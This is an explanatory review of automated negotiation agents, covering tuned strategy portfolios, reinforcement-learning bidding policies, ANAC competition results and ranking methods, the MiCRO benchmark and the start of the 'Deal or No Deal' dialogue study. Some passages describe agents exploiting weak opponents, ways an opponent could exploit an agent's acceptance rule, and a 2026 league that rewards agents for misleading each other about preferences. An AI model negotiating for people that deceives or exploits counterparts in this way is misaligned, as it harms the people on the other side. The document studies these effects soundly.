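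The test was also a little easier than a set of entirely new negotiations would have been. Renting and colleagues list the scenario EnergySmall-A in both the training set and the test set. Judging by their names, some test opponents, such as Farma17 and ParsCat2, are later versions of training opponents. These overlaps are small and probably didn't decide the tournament, but they mean that the drop from training to test may understate the drop against entirely unfamiliar opponents.

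### Nothing detects exploitation

Renting and colleagues concede that their method has no safeguard to tell users whether the portfolio still performs well or whether somebody is exploiting it. The strategies and the selector stay fixed after training. The agent keeps collecting facts about its opponents, but nothing compares its results with those it should be getting.

An opponent that knew the acceptance rule could exploit it. In the last few seconds, all three strategies in the tournament portfolio accept any offer at least as good as the average of the opponent's recent offers. The opponent could make offers worth 0.10 to the agent for the whole session, then make one worth 0.15 at the end. The agent would accept, since 0.15 is above the average and better than no deal.

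An opponent could also exploit the selector, which judges opponents by what happens when the agent plays θ1, as it always does in the first two encounters. The opponent could refuse to concede in those two negotiations, giving up both deals to appear very stubborn. If the selector responds with a strategy that concedes earlier, the opponent benefits in every later negotiation. Nobody has reported such an attack on this agent, but the tournament is weak evidence that the agent is safe from one, because programmers wrote all 16 opponents between 2012 and 2017, before the agent existed.

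The researchers also worry that people who can afford better agents will use them to become even richer. Each configuration took 1,200 hours of processor time, or 4,800 for all four strategies. A firm could easily pay for that, but a private customer negotiating with the firm's agent probably would not. The customer would also have trouble understanding why the agent behaves as it does.

In his dissertation, Renting is fairly critical of both methods. They combine so many components that others would find them hard to reproduce and develop further. People also designed the bidding formula and the instance features, which may not be able to express the best strategies. F(t), for instance, can only fall, so no choice of δ and e will give an agent that concedes early, sees that the opponent does not reciprocate, and puts more weight on its own utility again.

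## Learning to make offers by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need a concession formula, because it can choose its demand at every turn. Since 2019, researchers have used such policies to make more and more of the agent's decisions. The earlier policies chose only how much to demand. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that takes the offers themselves as input, composes its own offers and decides when to accept.

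### Learning how much to demand

The main obstacle was the number and variety of possible offers. A scenario may have tens of thousands of outcomes, and what an agent learns about particular laptops doesn't help it negotiate about a holiday. *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019), named for reinforcement learning, bidding, opponent model and acceptance, represents each offer by its utility to the agent. It divides the utility scale into ten equal bins and the time before the deadline into five. The policy observes the bins of the last two offers from each side and the current time bin, which gives about 50,000 possible situations. The agent's opening offer can come from any bin. After that, the policy moves its demand up one bin, down one bin or not at all.

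The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The entry estimates the reward the agent will eventually get. After each move, the agent corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and α, set to 0.15, controls the size of the correction. Suppose an entry is 0.50 and its move leads to a situation whose best entry is 0.80. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, the new value is 0.85 · 0.50 + 0.15 · 0.80 = 0.545. The reward comes only at the end of a negotiation, but over many negotiations these corrections spread its effect to the values of earlier moves. During training the agent makes a random move one time in ten, so it keeps trying alternatives.

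People designed the rest of the agent. A frequency count picks whichever offer in the chosen bin the opponent probably likes best, and the agent accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as its own next offer. In the example of A and B, deals R and S are worth 0.70 and 0.71 to A, so they fall in the same bin and the policy can't choose between them. The frequency count would pick R if it had estimated B's preferences correctly.

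Bakker and colleagues tested the agent in six scenarios against four simple opponents, with the agent moving first or second, which gave 48 settings. Two opponents conceded on a fixed schedule, one steadily and one in the Boulware manner, and two played tit-for-tat, matching the other side's recent concessions. They counted a policy as doing well if it scored at least two standard deviations above the average of an agent making random offers. Policies trained against one opponent in all six scenarios did well in 41 settings, and policies trained against all four opponents in one scenario did well in 39. The threshold was fairly low, but they aimed to show that the method could work, not to build a leading agent.

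The policies trained against all four opponents got no utility in four settings, all against tit-for-tat opponents with strongly opposed preferences. Three of these settings were in the smallest scenario with opposed preferences. The table gives the agent's utility in that scenario when it moved first and when it moved second.

| Opponent | Policy trained against this opponent only | Policy trained against all four |
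|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, version 1 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, version 2 | 0.73, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.00 |
| Steady conceder | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| Boulware | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.91, 0.92 |

Holding out works best against an opponent that concedes on a schedule. A tit-for-tat opponent concedes only after receiving better offers, and in this small scenario the agent could rarely improve an offer without giving up some of its own utility. Bakker and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which the policy did worse against one type of opponent and better against the other. If so, the trade-off was poor overall, because the eight results in the right-hand column average 0.56, compared with 0.77 for the specialised policies. Perhaps two past offers from each side were too few to distinguish the opponents, or Q-learning settled on a poor strategy.

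### Handing over more of the parts

Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, extended learning to accepting and choosing offers. Their templates are sets of tactics with adjustable parameters, somewhat like the configured agent's bidding formula, but trained networks set the parameters during the negotiation. According to Renting and colleagues, one policy decides whether to accept and another produces the offers. Bagga and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate "teacher" strategies, which reduced the time spent on random trial and error. They report that it beat the leading agents on individual and social efficiency. People still chose the tactics, the statistics that summarise past offers and the method for estimating the opponent's utility.

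Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021), in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, trained a separate bidding policy against each of several basic opponents. A neural network uses the current opponent's last 20 offers to estimate the probability that it resembles each of these, and the agent uses the policy trained against the most likely match. The agent can switch policies during a negotiation, whereas the portfolio agent described earlier chose one strategy for the whole session.

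Each policy observes the time and how much utility the last three offers from each side would give it. It outputs an exact target utility rather than a bin. The agent then searches all outcomes for the offer closest to that target. The search ignores the opponent's preferences, so if two deals are worth the same to the agent, it may well propose the one that is worse for the opponent.

The reward is the agent's own utility, except that a failed negotiation counts as −1. Suppose the agent can take a deal worth 0.50 or hold out for one worth 0.90. If no deal counted as zero, holding out would be the better choice when its chance of success was above 56%. With the penalty, the chance must be above 79%. The agent is therefore trained to be more cautious than if it maximized its own utility alone. The training goal also includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the agent harder to predict and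 exploit.

A component called the reviewer trains a policy against each new opponent and adds it only if it does at least 10% better against that opponent than the existing agent does. Sengupta and colleagues started with an opponent that made random offers, then added a Boulware agent and a tit-for-tat agent. The reviewer also replaced the policy trained against the random agent with the one trained against tit-for-tat, so the finished agent recognised three types of opponent but had only two policies. The reviewer then rejected new policies for each of the leading ANAC agents they tried, because the existing policies did nearly as well.

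The researchers did all the training in a single scenario, about buying a camera, and tested the agent in 18. Against seven leading agents from ANAC 2015 to 2017, the learned agent's average utility was 25% higher than the best average the seven had achieved among themselves. In a larger test, it also beat the averages of all 47 agents, though only 30 of the differences were statistically significant. The comparison slightly favoured the learned agent, because each rival's average included negotiations with a copy of itself and the learned agent's did not. The researchers still wrote the acceptance rule by hand, and they noticed that the policies' performance depended on which rule they used.

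### Reading the offers themselves

An agent that sees only its own utility for each offer cannot learn which issues matter to the opponent. If the opponent switches from fast to slow delivery and lowers the price, the two changes may cancel out in the agent's utility, so the policy observes no change. End-to-end learning avoids this by giving the policy the offers themselves and letting it choose every term of its own offers.

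Higa and colleagues did this in *Reward-based Negotiating Agent Strategies* (2023). An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and in their agent these correspond to the issues and values of one problem. According to Renting and colleagues, the policy therefore cannot be used on any other problem, and Higa and colleagues trained and tested it against one opponent at a time. People no longer had to design the tactics, but they had to train the agent again for each new problem.

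Renting and colleagues wanted one policy for problems of any size. They describe negotiation as a partially observable stochastic game, in which the players' actions move the game from one state to the next and each player sees everything in the state except the opponent's utility function and strategy. The reward is, as usual, the agent's own utility, or zero without a deal, with no discount for time.

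They represent the problem as a graph. One head node stands for the whole negotiation and connects to a node for each issue, which connects to a node for each possible value of that issue. Each node starts with a few numbers:

- The head node has the number of issues and the share of the time that has passed.
- An issue node has its weight in the agent's utility function and its number of values.
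- A value node has its score in the agent's utility function, whether it was in each side's last offer, and how often each side has offered it.

Suppose the issues are price (low, medium or high) and delivery (fast, normal or slow). The graph then has nine nodes, one head, two issues and six values. A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node u using those of its neighbours v:

h_u = φ(x_u, Σ a(x_u, x_v) · ψ(x_v))

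Here x_u is the node's current description and h_u its new one. The functions φ and ψ are learned, and so is a, which determines how much each neighbour counts. The same functions apply to every node in a layer, so a larger problem needs more calculations but no extra parameters.

The network has four such layers, the minimum needed for "slow delivery" to affect "low price", because information has to travel from the value to its issue, to the head, to the other issue and then to the other value. With fewer layers, the network could not adjust the price it offers in response to the opponent's behaviour on delivery.

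After the last layer, the network calculates a score for each of the six values and uses the head node to calculate two more, one for "accept" and one for "refuse". It converts the three price scores into probabilities and draws a price, and does the same for delivery. If the price scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the network draws "accept", the negotiation is over and the offer doesn't matter.

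The number of scores grows much more slowly than the number of outcomes. Ten issues with five values each give nearly ten million outcomes but need only 61 nodes and 50 offer scores. However, the agent draws each term separately, so it cannot, for example, alternate at random between "low price, slow delivery" and "high price, fast delivery" without sometimes proposing one of the other two combinations.

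### How the policy improves

Renting and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agent first collects 6,000 moves with its current policy π_k. For each move, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the result was than the network had predicted for that situation. It then looks for a new policy π that maximises the average of

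min( ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ), with ρ = π(a|o) / π_k(a|o).

Adv is the advantage, o is the agent's observation, and ρ measures how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the action a. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the agent demanded a low price, a move that had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +0.3. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the expression from 0.30 to 0.36, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage had instead been −0.3, the algorithm would lower the probability, but lowering it below 0.08 wouldn't increase the expression further. The algorithm goes over the same 6,000 moves 30 times, so without this limit, a few lucky negotiations could change the policy drastically.

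### Good results against simple opponents, then a sharp fall

Each training run lasted 2 million steps, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. The negotiations had a deadline of 40 rounds, and the problems had between 200 and 1,000 outcomes. The four simple opponents were a Boulware agent, a conceder, a steady conceder, and an agent that made random offers and accepted anything worth more than 0.6 to it. The researchers tested each trained policy in 1,000 negotiations against each opponent.

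They first compared the graph network with their own reproduction of Higa and colleagues' method on a single fixed problem. The graph network did about as well, so its flexibility had reduced performance little or not at all. They then generated a new problem at random for every negotiation, and the policy still did well against all four opponents on problems it had never seen. This is an advance on earlier end-to-end agents because a buyer rarely faces exactly the same choice twice.

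Renting's last experiment added 14 agents from the 2022 edition of ANAC, making a pool of 18 opponents. The policy trained against this pool did much worse against all of them, including the four that the earlier policy had handled well.

Unfamiliar opponents cannot explain the fall, because the policy had trained with all 18. The researchers tested it on new problems but not against new opponents, so even the good results show only that it can handle new problems.

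One of their explanations is that the policy gets too little information about past offers. Each value node holds only the last offers and overall frequencies. Suppose one seller asks for a high price twice and then a medium price three times, while another alternates between medium and high, starting and ending with medium. The first may be conceding, while the second probably isn't. But both sellers' last price is medium, and both asked for a high price two-fifths of the time and a medium price three-fifths of the time, so the network receives the same information from the price nodes.

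This could explain why results also fell against the simple opponents. Suppose half the opponents give in at the end and half never do. Waiting earns 0.90 against the first group and nothing against the second, while conceding earns 0.60 against the first and 0.40 against the second. An agent that can tell the groups apart averages 0.65. One that can't averages 0.45 by always waiting and 0.50 by always conceding, so it learns to concede. It then gets 0.60 instead of 0.90 against the opponents that would have given in, even though those opponents haven't changed.

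The same amount of training also had to cover more opponents, which may have contributed. Renting and colleagues present their explanations as likely but did not test them, for instance by giving the policy the full sequence of offers.

### Why a game of chicken is hard to learn

Their other explanation is that the ANAC agents often play a game of chicken. To do well against them, a policy has to make a long series of nearly meaningless moves before the one that matters. Reinforcement learning finds good moves by trying them, and the policy seldom gets far enough to try that one.

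Suppose an opponent repeats one poor offer for 39 rounds and makes a good one in the 40th. An untrained policy that accepts each offer with a probability of one half will reach the last round about once in 550 billion negotiations. A policy that refuses 95% of the time would get there in about 14% of them, but training against this opponent doesn't reward the untrained policy for refusing more often until it has seen the good offer. An opponent that concedes steadily is much easier to learn from, because each extra round brings a slightly better offer and the policy can learn to wait a little longer at a time.

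*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation by Herbert Chang, shows how this gradual learning can go too far. Chang trained one network to accept or refuse offers and another to make them. The two sides had 20 rounds to agree on three issues, and the agent received a reward of −1 if they failed. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, the accepting network learned to wait longer and longer, until it missed the deadline and its reward collapsed. Chang compares this to walking along a cliff, because the best time to accept is right before the worst outcome.

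The trained networks tended to finish negotiating before the deadline, although without a discount the best time to finish was the last possible moment. The offering network's negotiations ended after an average of 15.1 rounds with a steady conceder and 16.9 with a Boulware opponent. It still obtained more than 80% of the best possible result. Exploration made it riskier to negotiate close to the deadline, because a network has to vary its moves to find better ones, and a random refusal at that point can lose the deal.

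### What learned bargainers do to each other

Chang also trained the offering and accepting networks against each other. At first the offering network kept most of the value, and the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting network began to refuse offers, and both networks' rewards dropped to −1. The offering network then started to offer more.

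Game theorists would call this refusal a non-credible threat, because carrying it out also hurts the side that makes it. Chang regards the result as a departure from classical theory and compares it to the evolution of fairness in populations where players know one another's reputation. But unlike in a single negotiation, the same two networks meet thousands of times during training. Each refusal changes what the offering network does next, so refusing can increase a network's reward later even if it reduces it now. Chang did not test the networks in cross-play, so it is unknown whether the threat would work on a partner that had not been through this training.

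The network behaved differently against fixed opponents. Each side's most valued issue was the other's least valued, and winning all three issues would score 6. Against a simple tit-for-tat agent, the network moved towards taking all of its two favourite issues, which would score 5 for itself and 3 for the other side. Against a tit-for-tat agent that estimated the network's preferences, it learned to settle within four moves near the Nash bargaining solution, worth 4 to each. Chang concludes that learned agents exploit simple opponents and cooperate with more sophisticated ones. However, only the second test had a discount, which gave the network another reason to settle quickly, and all the experiments used a single set of preferences.

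Two student projects at Delft suggest that training an agent more, or giving it a better record of its opponent, doesn't by itself produce more agreements. Jurševskis's *Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play* compared a PPO agent trained in the usual way with one trained against itself. Self-play raised average utility against ten other agents from 0.671 to 0.704, but lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 98.8% to 81.2%. The agent's average utility per deal rose from about 0.68 to 0.87. It had learned to hold out, like the configured agent that saved its concessions for the last fraction of a second.

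In *Learning a Latent Representation of the Opponent in Automated Negotiation*, Gaghi had a PPO agent store a number after each negotiation describing how the opponent conceded, for use at their next meeting. The number settled within the first negotiation, and later meetings brought no improvement. Across nine opponents, the agent's own utility averaged 0.887, against 0.855 for a hand-written conceder. Its opponents averaged about 0.576, against 0.701 for the conceder's opponents. The agent, which was rewarded only for its own utility, gained 0.03 while the other side lost about four times as much. Against the most difficult opponent, it reached a deal only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the conceder, and its own utility was also lower than the conceder's.

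### Should agents learn to play chicken at all?

Renting and colleagues suggest that discouraging the game of chicken may be better than training agents to win it, since the game is inefficient and arguably undesirable. Renting repeats this suggestion in the 2025 dissertation, which reprints the study with the same experiments and slightly more cautious claims. The proposed next steps are to give the policy the raw sequence of offers and a learned description of the opponent.

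The suggestion makes sense from a planner's perspective, because waiting creates no value in these experiments. A better learning algorithm could make matters worse, since two agents that had both learned to wait would fail more often with each other than with the opponents they trained against.

But an individual designer can't do much about it, because waiting benefits an agent as long as some opponents yield at the last moment. The people who set the rules could do more, for instance by restoring the discount factors that most of these experiments left out.

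Chang derives how much difference this would make when the two sides are dividing a single sum. If the opponent concedes with parameter e (the same parameter as in the configured agent's formula) and the sum shrinks by a factor d each round, the best time to accept is

t = −1 / (e · ln d),

or the deadline if that comes first. With a deadline of 20 rounds and a steady conceder (e = 1), a loss of 10% per round brings the best time forward from the last round to about round 9. Against a Boulware opponent with e = 0.3, the agent should still wait until the end, even if the sum shrinks by 15% per round. By then only about 4% of it is left. A discount therefore helps only if it also persuades the designers of stubborn agents to concede earlier. If they leave their agents unchanged, it makes the waiting more expensive for both sides without making it any shorter.

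## A competition for learning agents, and why its ranking depends on the measure

ANAC's organisers change the challenge almost every year. In the first three editions, two agents negotiated at a time and couldn't store information between sessions. They could in 2013, but opponents were anonymous, so an agent couldn't adapt to any particular one. The 2014 edition removed storage and used scenarios with around 10^30 possible deals. From 2015, agents negotiated in groups of three, and in 2019 and 2020 they knew only part of their own preferences. In 2017 ANAC began adding leagues for special problems such as supply chains and the game of Diplomacy, and the original contest became the Automated Negotiation League.

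In 2021 the organisers asked for agents that learn from repeated encounters with the same opponents. Every pair of agents negotiated over the same scenarios, so an agent could have gained an unfair advantage by remembering a scenario it had already negotiated with another opponent. To prevent this, the organisers controlled when agents could read their own records. Only eight teams entered, and only two of their agents learned. Renting, who helped to run the league, thinks the complicated system discouraged people from entering.

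### The 2022 rules and entrants

The 2022 league solved the problem by never using a scenario twice. *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Each agent met every other agent 50 times in a row, each time in a new, randomly generated scenario with 4 to 10 issues and 200 to 10,000 outcomes. A session lasted at most 60 seconds, and agents scored zero if they reached no deal. Agents knew their opponent's name and could save anything in a folder.

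A random scenario may favour one side, so the organisers ran the tournament again with the utility functions swapped and the folders emptied. They ran this pair of tournaments five times, for a total of 85,500 negotiations. In its call for entries, the Automated Negotiation League offered $200 each for the highest average utility and the highest average social welfare.

Eleven of the 19 agents learned between sessions, mostly in simple ways. Tjaronchery10Agent refused to concede in its first few meetings with an opponent and became a little more willing to concede if that failed. DreamTeam109Agent recorded how fast each opponent moved so that it could guess which offer would be the last and accept it. It also became less choosy with opponents against which it had done poorly.

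DreamTeam109Agent won both prizes. Its average utility was 0.7247, compared with 0.7238 for ChargingBoul. LuckyAgent2022 came last with 0.301 because of a bug in its learning mechanism.

For his dissertation, Renting let the team repair LuckyAgent2022 and then ran a larger tournament of 427,500 negotiations. ChargingBoul won with 0.739, the repaired agent came second with 0.724, and DreamTeam109Agent fell to third with 0.721. The original lead was small enough that chance alone could have reversed it, but the repair also changed the results of every agent that met LuckyAgent2022.

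### Own utility, social welfare and equilibrium

The table gives results from the rerun for five of the agents, with their rank among the 19 in brackets.

| Agent | Own utility | Social welfare | Negotiations with a deal | Own utility against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 (1st) | 1.435 (6th) | 89.1% | 0.809 |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 (4th) | 1.316 (11th) | 81.2% | 0.767 |
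| Agent007 | 0.660 (8th) | 1.511 (1st) | 99.0% | 0.791 |
| MiCROAgent | 0.640 (10th) | 1.155 (15th) | 70.9% | 0.820 |
| AgentFish | 0.590 (16th) | 1.501 (2nd) | 99.7% | 0.772 |

AgentFish almost always reached a deal, but its opponents got most of the benefit, with an average utility of 0.911. Agents with high individual utility generally also had fairly high social welfare, but the best agents on one measure were not the best on the other. Across the tournament, 18.4% of negotiations ended without a deal.

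Renting also ranked the agents by a third method, taken from game theory. Suppose two people each choose one of the 19 agents to negotiate for them, and both know how every agent does against every other. Their choices are an equilibrium if neither person would gain by switching alone. Two ChargingBouls are not an equilibrium, because either person would get 0.822 instead of 0.809 by switching to MiCROAgent. The only equilibria in which both people choose the same agent are two MiCROAgents and two SuperAgents.

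| Agent chosen | Utility if the other side uses MiCROAgent | Utility if the other side uses SuperAgent |
|---|---|---|
| MiCROAgent | 0.820 | 0.657 |
| SuperAgent | 0.607 | 0.767 |

Both people would prefer the equilibrium with two MiCROAgents, but someone who expects the other side to use SuperAgent should choose SuperAgent. There are also equilibria in which people choose at random, but all are worse. In the best of these, each person picks SuperAgent 66% of the time and expects a score of only 0.712.

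So the tenth-placed agent is the best choice under this method. Renting acknowledges that the method has weaknesses. It assumes perfectly rational people who know the whole table, and a new agent could remove an equilibrium by doing better against one of the two agents in it.

### How the other entrants change the ranking

An average gives every opponent the same weight, so adding one agent can change how the others rank. The next table shows two small tournaments, one without ProcrastinAgent and one with it, calculated from Renting's results for individual pairs.

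| Agent | Average among three agents | Average after ProcrastinAgent joins |
|---|---|---|
| MiCROAgent | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| ChargingBoul | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| AgentFO2 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| ProcrastinAgent | – | 0.52 |

MiCROAgent drops from first to third because it and ProcrastinAgent hardly ever reach a deal, so they score only 0.104 and 0.085 against each other. ProcrastinAgent changes which agent wins, even though it comes last.

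Renting calculated the ranking for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 agents. Every agent won some of them. ChargingBoul won about 179,000 of the roughly 262,000 groups it belonged to, while SmartAgent, last in the full tournament, won 583. An agent's rank depended on both its own quality and which other agents were in the group.

The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. DreamTeam109Agent came first in the scenarios where the two sides' preferences conflicted most and seventh in those where they conflicted least.

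### When the results go round in a circle

A higher-ranked agent does not always beat a lower-ranked one, where beating an opponent means getting a higher average utility than it does when the two meet. Three of the 2022 agents each beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

| Pair | Utility of the first agent | Utility of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul and GEAAgent | 0.785 | 0.630 |
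| GEAAgent and DreamTeam109Agent | 0.758 | 0.739 |
| DreamTeam109Agent and ChargingBoul | 0.797 | 0.705 |

The gap in the middle row is small but probably real, because the standard error of each score is only about 0.005. No ranking of the three agents fits all three results. Ranking them by average score puts DreamTeam109Agent first at 0.768, ChargingBoul second at 0.745 and GEAAgent last at 0.694, but this hides GEAAgent's win over DreamTeam109Agent.

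Counting wins wouldn't help rank the agents, because in a mixed-motive setting an agent can outscore every opponent and still do badly. MiCROAgent got more than its opponent in all 18 of its pairings but came tenth on average utility, because in many of them both sides got little.

Renting looked for a better ranking method and found none that convinced him. Elo ratings, used in chess, assume that if agent A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Entering copies of the same agent also changes the ratings. Nash averaging works only for zero-sum games. α-rank can handle mixed motives, but its ranking depended too much on a parameter the user has to set. Methods based on voting ignore the size of the scores and use only their order.

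### Scoring agents that keep changing

Learning adds a further difficulty because agents change during a tournament, so the winner can depend on how many meetings the organisers schedule. In an invented example, agent X always scores 0.70, while agent Y scores 0.50 in its first 40 meetings and 0.80 after that. After 50 meetings, Y's average is 0.56 and X is far ahead. They draw level at 120 meetings, and after 1,000 Y leads with an average of 0.79.

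Real opponents may be learning at the same time, so Y's later score may never settle. Renting tested this with a tournament of 1,000 rounds instead of 50. Scores changed most in the first 400 rounds, but small changes after that still altered the ranking. AgentFO2 got steadily worse as it gained experience.

To measure how much the learning helped, Renting ran the tournament again and emptied the agents' folders after every negotiation. DreamTeam109Agent fell from third place to 17th. SmartAgent rose from last place to eighth, so its learning had been hurting its results. ChargingBoul won with or without its memory.

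Renting concludes that agents with a learning mechanism clearly did better. In the rerun, the eleven learning agents averaged about 0.67 and the other eight 0.62, and the top four all learned. But stronger teams may have been more likely to build agents that learn. DreamTeam109Agent's fall is better evidence that learning can help, although Renting notes that it may also mean the agent depended on its memory. He suggests that future competitions judge agents partly on single encounters, which would discourage such dependence.

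### How MiCRO works

The agent that did best in the equilibrium analysis neither learns nor models its opponent. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*, introduced the strategy behind it. The name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", and the strategy works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, the agent lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
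2. On each turn it counts the different offers it has made (m) and the different offers it has received (n).
3. If m is no larger than n, it is ready to make a new offer, the next one on its list.
4. If m is larger than n, it repeats one of its old offers, chosen at random.
5. It accepts the opponent's offer if that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

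It never proposes or accepts anything worse than no deal. It needs only the preference order of the deals, not their exact utilities, and it does not take time into account.

Suppose A and B from the earlier example both use MiCRO. A's list is P, Q, S, R, and B's is R, S, Q, P. A opens with P, and B answers with R. B has made a new offer, so A moves on to Q, and B replies with S. The next deal on A's list is also S, so A accepts it. If B opens instead, the offers are R, P, S, Q, and B accepts Q. Both results are Pareto-efficient, as agreements between two MiCRO agents always are.

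If B only repeats R, A offers P, then Q, and then repeats those two until time runs out. This makes MiCRO hard to exploit, but it also loses deals, because MiCRO makes no further concessions to an opponent that repeats itself until the last second.

MiCRO treats any new offer from its opponent as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the previous offer, because the opponent may still have accepted less utility for itself. Ordinary tit-for-tat measures a concession by how much the offer improves its own utility.

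### Do the standard problems reward learning?

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the leading agents of ANAC 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019. MiCRO came first or tied for first every time, but its lead was at most about 0.02 when agents didn't play against copies of themselves. Two MiCRO agents also formed an equilibrium in all four experiments. The agents from 2018 and 2019 were at some disadvantage because they were designed for three-party negotiations and partly known preferences.

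De Jonge attributes this to the usual test scenarios being too symmetrical. Two MiCRO agents go down their lists at the same speed, so they meet at a deal ranked about equally high on both. If the Nash bargaining solution is 50th on both lists, they will find it without knowing anything about each other. If it is 10th on one and 1,000th on the other, they will probably agree on something else. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, each side's utility where the lists meet was within 0.1 of its utility at the Nash solution.

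The random scenarios of 2022 were only slightly less symmetrical. In about a third of them, two MiCRO agents would reach exactly the deal with the highest social welfare. Renting found that all the agents, not just MiCRO, did better in such scenarios, and that the ranking hardly changed between symmetrical and asymmetrical ones. Symmetry may therefore explain why MiCRO finds good deals with a copy of itself, but not much about who wins a tournament.

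*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extends the strategy to three or more parties. The agent makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. If it matched the most generous opponent instead, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party benefited. By itself, the new rule could leave three agents stuck, with one accepting an old offer that another keeps refusing, so the strategy also counts accepting an offer as a concession.

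The extended MiCRO averaged 0.814 against three past ANAC winners, and the runner-up averaged 0.805, a difference that may not be statistically significant. It was again an equilibrium for all three parties to use MiCRO. But when one party used MiCRO and another used PonPoko, the 2017 winner, MiCRO was the worst of the four choices for the third party.

These results suggest that, on the standard problems, learning helps mainly when there are weak opponents to exploit. Renting interprets the 2022 results the same way. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation, and the results don't show that it is useless. De Jonge offers MiCRO as a benchmark, not as a strategy for practical use. If a complicated agent cannot beat MiCRO on these problems, there is not yet evidence that its complexity helps.

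### Why hold competitions at all

Much of this criticism was possible only because the competition requires entrants to submit their source code, which the organisers add to a public platform. This let Renting repair one agent, wipe the memories of the others and repeat the tournament, and it let de Jonge test a new strategy against champions from ten years earlier. Aydoğan and colleagues count this shared collection of agents and scenarios among the competition's main purposes.

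The competition's library of past entrants also supplies opponents that a researcher would not have thought of. The configured agents described earlier trained and competed against past entrants, and testing against 14 agents from 2022 revealed the limits of the graph-network policy. Without the library, researchers would probably test their agents against a few simple programs of their own.

But Renting argues that adding a strong new agent to a library used as a benchmark changes the benchmark without necessarily improving it, so an agent that beats the latest set may only be specialised to that set. He would rather researchers worked on particular applications, such as scheduling meetings, where the task helps determine what counts as success.

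The league has changed its measure of success more than once. The Automated Negotiation League's 2021 call made the highest average utility the winning criterion, and the 2022 call added social welfare. The Automated Negotiation League (2026) forbids agents to save anything between negotiations and rewards them for misleading each other. Each agent scores its gain over no deal, scaled so that the best possible deal is worth 1. The two sides also divide one extra point, worth as much as the best possible deal, in proportion to how accurately each has estimated the other's preferences. If A's estimate has an accuracy of 0.9 and B's 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the point and B 0.4. An agent can increase its share by hiding its own preferences or by estimating its opponent's more accurately.

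## Learning to bargain in words: the Deal or No Deal experiment

The agents described so far exchange complete offers in a fixed format. People usually bargain in sentences, which can also carry reasons, hints and bluffs. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English. The networks were tiny compared with today's language models and could negotiate only over books, hats and balls. They did very well against the program they had practised with, but much less well against people.

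### The task and the human dialogues

Two players see the same five to seven items and have to divide them by exchanging messages. The items are worth a total of 10 points to each player, but neither knows the other's values. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. When one of them declares a deal, each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if the records differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

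Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Workers earned $0.15 per dialogue and another $0.05 for a maximum score, so they had little reason to bargain for long. They agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 on average, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-efficient.

### From imitation to practice

The first agent only imitated these people. Its network took one player's values and the conversation so far as input and learned to predict the next word. Another part of the network predicted the split from the finished conversation. The agent wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. One likely reason is that people word acceptances in only a few ways but counter-offers in many, so each acceptance phrase is more probable than any particular counter-offer.

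The second agent started as a copy of the first and then practised by reinforcement learning. After each conversation, the algorithm gave every word x_t that the agent had produced the reward

R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's own score, μ its average score so far, T the length of the dialogue and γ a discount factor of 0.95. The partner's score doesn't appear in the formula. If the agent scores 8 and its average is 6, its last word gets a reward of about 2 and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.7. If there is no deal, the last word gets about −6.

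Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, although only one of the two copies learned. The other remained the original imitation model throughout the 4,086 practice conversations, so the learning agent could adapt to that model's particular behavior, just as earlier agents had adapted to fixed tournament opponents.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The researchers also gave the agent a way to plan, which they called dialogue rollouts. Because the network had learned to predict both players' words, it could play out a conversation by itself. At each turn, the agent does the following:

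1. It generates ten possible messages.
2. For each message, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times.
3. It calculates its own score at the end of each simulation and multiplies it by the estimated probability of the predicted split, since the two players score only if their records match.
4. It sends the message with the highest average.

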